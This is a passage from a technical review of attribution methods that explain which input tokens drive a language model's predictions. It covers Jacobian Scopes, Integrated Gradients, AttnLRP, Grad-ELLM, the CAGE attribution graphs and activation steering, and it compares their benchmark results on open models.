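- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, so it measures what makes y longer. A longer y makes the model more confident. Doubling its length turns raw scores of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, and the probability of the first word rises from 0.73 to 0.88.
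- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y would alter the probabilities most, as measured by KL divergence. If the model is torn between "film" and "movie" and gives other words no chance, this is the direction that separates those two words.

The Fisher direction is the leading eigenvector of Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the vector of probabilities of all the words. Computing it requires no further pass through the network. Neither Fisher nor Temperature Scope requires the user to choose a word to explain, which helps when many continuations are acceptable, as in translation.

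The researchers tested the scores on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and on two datasets. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which people can guess only if they read the whole passage. In IWSLT2017, it predicts the last word of an English translation of a German talk. For 1,000 passages from each dataset, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct word, where more negative values are better. Integrated Gradients used 20 steps and a zero baseline. Like Input × Gradient, it scored each token by the norm of its products.

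| Model | LAMBADA, Integrated Gradients | LAMBADA, Input × Gradient | LAMBADA, Fisher | IWSLT, Integrated Gradients | IWSLT, Input × Gradient | IWSLT, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.77 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.15 |
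| Gemma-3 1B | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

Random tokens scored between −0.18 and −0.42, so every method found words that mattered. The paper reports that the best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations. This comparison slightly favours the Scopes, because the researchers chose the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, using the same results they then tested. Fisher Scope alone still has the better average in 11 of the 12 combinations, but its lead over Input × Gradient is small, at 0.02 to 0.11.

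Integrated Gradients clearly won only with Gemma-3 4B on IWSLT. The test should have favoured it, since the zero vectors that replaced the tokens were also its baseline. When padding replaced the tokens instead, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations, including Gemma-3 4B on IWSLT.

### Does the path fail on language models?

Appendix A.8 of *Jacobian Scopes* concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models and takes about 20 times the computation because it uses 20 steps. The paper supports its explanation for the poor performance with one worked example, not a benchmark.

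In the example, Llama 3.2 1B predicted that a person was "liberal", and Semantic Scope gave the highest score to "Columbia", the person's university. Integrated Gradients gave much more weight to the first few tokens of the text, which hid the role of "Columbia". The researchers then plotted the gradients along the path. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first tokens. Further along, they were often largest for function words such as "and".

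The paper's explanation is attention sinks, the tendency of these models to put a lot of attention on the first tokens regardless of what they are. Normalisation may also contribute. Llama, like BERT, normalises each token's vector before the first attention layer, so making a vector 20 times shorter leaves that layer's input unchanged but makes the gradient through the normalisation about 20 times as large. Summing a token's products would cancel this effect, but the paper uses their norm instead.

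The benchmark only partly supports the appendix. Integrated Gradients did much worse than a single gradient on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B, but the two performed about equally on both Qwen models. If attention sinks spoiled the integration path in every language model, Integrated Gradients should have done much worse on Qwen too. The benchmark also didn't measure how much weight the early tokens received.

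### Integrated Gradients for steering

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, came to the opposite view of Integrated Gradients. They use it to steer a model, which means changing its internal activations while it writes so that its answers become, for example, more truthful. The method works as follows for text:

1. Take 50 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a worse one. Explain the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the worse one, using Integrated Gradients with five steps.
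2. Add up each token's products, keeping the sign, and pick the three most positive and the three most negative tokens.
3. Replace each group with the baseline in turn, and record how the activations change at the last token in every layer.
4. Combine the changes from all the prompts into one vector per layer, using principal component analysis to find the direction they have in common.
5. Add these vectors to the activations whenever the model answers a new question, and rescale the result to its original length.

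The attribution takes little compute because it treats each answer as a single quantity. If the two answers take separate passes, step 1 needs 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 forward and backward passes. New answers need no attribution, and steering slowed generation by less than 4 per cent.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 34.2 per cent correctly without steering and 47.4 per cent with it. The best alternative steering method reached 44.6 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues chose Integrated Gradients partly to avoid saturation, and report that comparing it with other attribution methods supported the choice.

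These results conflict with the deletion results less directly than they seem to. *Jacobian Scopes* tested whether each ranking found the tokens behind one predicted word, whereas Nguyen and colleagues mainly tested whether steering improved a model's answers. The steering vector combines 50 prompts, so errors in single rankings may average out, and the model can improve even if many of the selected tokens are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' method also differs from the rival steering methods in more than the choice of tokens, so its lead over them is weak evidence about the quality of the attribution.

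One result on TruthfulQA bears on faithfulness. Removing the tokens with the most negative attributions made two models favour the preferred answer more, and removing those with the most positive attributions made them favour it less. The signs were therefore informative, and taking a norm would have discarded them. Explaining the difference between two answers may also help, because the subtraction cancels any excess weight on early tokens that is the same for both answers.

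### Passing relevance backwards with AttnLRP

AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It starts with the raw score of the predicted word and divides it among the inputs of the last layer, then among the inputs of the layer before, and so on back to the tokens. The amount that each number receives is its relevance. Each type of operation has its own rule:

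- In a linear layer, every output is a sum of products, and each input receives relevance in proportion to its product. If an output of 4 is the sum of 3 and 1, the inputs get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
- At a normalisation step or a function that acts on single numbers, relevance passes through unchanged.
- Where two changing quantities are multiplied, such as an attention weight and the vector it weights, each gets half the relevance of their product.
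- At the softmax that produces the attention weights, a raw attention score xᵢ with weight sᵢ gets xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣR). Rᵢ is the relevance of its weight, and ΣR is the relevance of all the weights together.

Suppose an attention step puts a weight of 0.75 on "wonderful", whose value is 2, and 0.25 on "slow", whose value is −2. The output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and its relevance is also 1. The value and attention weight of "wonderful" each get half of 1.5, or 0.75. The value and weight of "slow" each get −0.25.

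The two attention weights have a combined relevance of 0.5. Raw attention scores of about 1.10 and 0 produce weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the softmax rule gives "wonderful" a relevance of 1.10 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.41 and "slow" a relevance of 0. The remaining 0.09 goes to a constant term in the approximation, so the relevance of the tokens need not add up exactly to the output.

For an output of A × V, Input × Gradient gives each factor a score of A × V, so the two scores add up to twice the output. Halving the products corrects this. Letting relevance pass unchanged through normalisation avoids the near-zero dot products that Input × Gradient probably gave on BERT.

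AttnLRP applies all its rules in a modified backward pass, so it takes one forward and one backward pass per explained token, or 500 for the example answer. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, it lacks implementation invariance. Achtibat and colleagues reported that AttnLRP was more faithful than Integrated Gradients and other methods on models including Llama 2 and Mixtral. Neither *Jacobian Scopes* nor Huang and Chan included it in their comparisons, so its rank among the newer methods is unknown.

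### Gradients and attention together

Grad-ELLM, the method that Huang and Chan propose, also needs one backward pass per token. It combines a gradient with attention inside each layer:

score of token i in one layer = max(0, λᵢ × Σ_c w_c × vᵢ_c)

Here vᵢ is the vector that token i contributes to the attention step, and c indexes its components. The gradient w_c measures how strongly the predicted word's raw score responds to component c of the attention output. The factor λᵢ is the similarity between the current position and token i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, if the gradients are 0.5 and −0.2, the vector is (2, 1) and the rescaled similarity is 0.8, the token's score is 0.8 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.64. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

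Huang and Chan use the rescaled similarity instead of the attention weight because softmax gives most tokens a weight close to zero. Grad-ELLM therefore spreads its scores over more tokens than most methods. It also sets negative scores to zero, so it can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

### A test that controls how much text remains

Some tests of these methods treat a token's attribution score as the probability of keeping it. A token with a score of 0.9 stays in the text 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise a zero vector takes its place. The test then measures how much the model's predictions change. Huang and Chan point out that a method with higher scores keeps more words, which improves its sufficiency even if it ranks the words less well. On IMDB with Llama 3.1 8B, Integrated Gradients kept 18 words on average, Grad-ELLM 62 and random scores 80. Their results on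 the old sufficiency measure, where higher is better, were 0.089, 0.138 and 0.132 respectively, so random scores beat Integrated Gradients.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a set share. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, for example, gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01 and lowers the average from 0.47 to 0.33 without changing the order. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent, with 15 random draws for each, and report the area under the resulting curve. For comprehensiveness, they use each score as the probability of removing a token rather than keeping it.

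The table averages the paper's results over five datasets and two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Higher is better for both measures, unlike in ERASER. The times are for one IMDB review with Llama. Value Zeroing sets each token's vectors to zero in turn and measures the effect.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
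| DeepLIFT | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 steps | 0.68 | 0.48 | 6.45 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.64 | 0.48 | 45.20 |
| Random scores | 0.64 | 0.40 | – |

No method clearly led on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this lead is fragile. On one model, it came entirely from BoolQ, where scores were several times as high as on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on that model would be 0.55, behind attention and Value Zeroing at 0.57. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model, picking the setting that did best in the same kind of test, but left most of the other methods at their default settings.

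The extra steps in Integrated Gradients did not improve its results here. On Llama 3.1 70B, its average comprehensiveness was slightly lower than that of random scores (0.366 against 0.377).

Huang and Chan's curves show that the methods beat random scores only when the share of words kept was set above about half. This is worrying for rationales in general, which usually keep 10 to 30 per cent of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs more context to do the task or the methods rank the most important words wrongly.

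### Influence through earlier sentences

The attribution scores for a generated word cover both the prompt and the words generated before it, but people usually want to know which parts of the prompt mattered. The usual approach drops the scores of the generated words and adds up each prompt word's scores across the answer. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores the prompt's indirect influence through earlier generated words.

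Suppose a prompt says that a crate holds 6 bottles, that Ann buys 4 crates and that she drinks 2 bottles. The model writes "Ann has 24 bottles" and then "22 are left". The final sentence may depend mostly on the 24 and only a little on the two sentences about crates. Their method, CAGE, follows the influence back in three steps:

1. Use any attribution algorithm to score the influence of all earlier text on each generated token, then average the scores over sentences.
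2. Replace negative scores with zero, and divide by the total so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1.
3. Pass the share of each generated sentence on to the sentences that influenced it, until everything has reached the prompt.

If "22 are left" gets 0.7 of its influence from "Ann has 24 bottles" and 0.3 from the drinking, the usual approach credits only the drinking. If the first generated sentence depends equally on the two sentences about crates, CAGE gives each of them 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the drinking 0.3. With the shares from step 2 in a matrix A, the calculation for all sentences at once is:

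total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A covers direct influence, A² covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one.

Solving this takes little time, but CAGE doesn't reduce the computation needed for the underlying attribution. With 20-step Integrated Gradients, the setting in the paper, a 500-token answer takes 10,000 forward and backward passes. Deleting whole sentences takes far fewer, because a single forward pass without one sentence shows the effect on every later sentence. A nine-sentence prompt with a three-sentence answer takes about a dozen passes.

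Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE by replacing prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and recording the probability of the original output. The table gives one of the paper's two versions of the area under the resulting curve. Lower is better, since the area is smaller when the probability falls faster. In MorehopQA, the model answers questions that need several steps of reasoning. In Facts, it lists some of the nine claims in the prompt.

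| Model and dataset | Integrated Gradients, direct | Integrated Gradients, CAGE | Deletion, direct | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MorehopQA | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MorehopQA | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Llama 3 8B, Facts | 0.299 | 0.290 | 0.245 | 0.227 |
| Qwen 3 8B, Facts | 0.210 | 0.202 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

With these models and datasets, CAGE improved all 40 results for five attribution methods and both versions of the area, by 11 per cent on average. The abstract's figure of 40 per cent is for a different measure, the proportion of relevant sentences that received a roughly equal share of the attribution in arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. Integrated Gradients hardly benefited on that measure, as its score rose on two models and fell slightly on the other two.

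The choice of attribution algorithm mattered more than the graph. In three of the four rows above, deletion without CAGE did better than Integrated Gradients with it. But the comparison favours deletion, because both deletion and the test replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens to score them.

Step 2 also has drawbacks, although the paper found that without it, large values multiplied along the graph until one sentence dominated. Dividing by the total makes the influences on each sentence add up to 1, even if the earlier text hardly affected it. Replacing negative scores with zero removes any sentence that made the answer less likely, including one the model considered and rejected.

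### Models trained for the test

As in the tests on classifiers, the choice of replacement can decide the result. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, Input × Gradient did much better than Integrated Gradients when zero vectors replaced the top tokens (−1.56 against −0.69), but the two were almost level when padding replaced the same tokens (−0.80 against −0.81).

Madsen and colleagues argue in their August 2026 paper on Steerling-8B that no attribution algorithm can solve this problem for an ordinary model, because the model wasn't trained on texts with words replaced. Gemma, for example, wasn't trained to handle a zero vector in the middle of a sentence, so its reaction to one is weak evidence of how it uses the missing word. Steerling-8B avoids this problem when the replacement is a mask, because it was trained on masked texts.

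The Gemma results fit this argument, but the argument is stronger against blanking out tokens than against other changes. Leaving out a whole sentence or replacing one name with another usually produces normal text, the kind any large language model has seen in training. Developers can therefore test an ordinary model with such changes, although they can't isolate every word this way. Those who need word-level scores would have to switch to a model like Steerling-8B.

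### Without access to the weights

Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, the three Scopes, AttnLRP and Grad-ELLM all need a backward pass, so they require access to the model's weights. The steering method by Nguyen and colleagues also has to change the activations. Value Zeroing doesn't need gradients, but it has the same restriction because it changes vectors inside the model. Customers of a closed model therefore can't run any of these methods, although the company behind it can.

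Deletion needs only the probability of the original answer after each change to the prompt, and CAGE can build its graph from those probabilities. Some services don't report them, or report them only for text the model has just written, so a customer can't score a fixed answer. With these services, a customer can leave out one sentence of the prompt at a time, ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answer changes. For a ten-sentence prompt, collecting 20 answers for each version, including the full prompt, takes 220 requests. This works well for short answers such as "yes" or "no", but two long answers almost always differ in wording, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

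Running Integrated Gradients on an open model that gives the same answer is not a substitute, because it explains only the open model.
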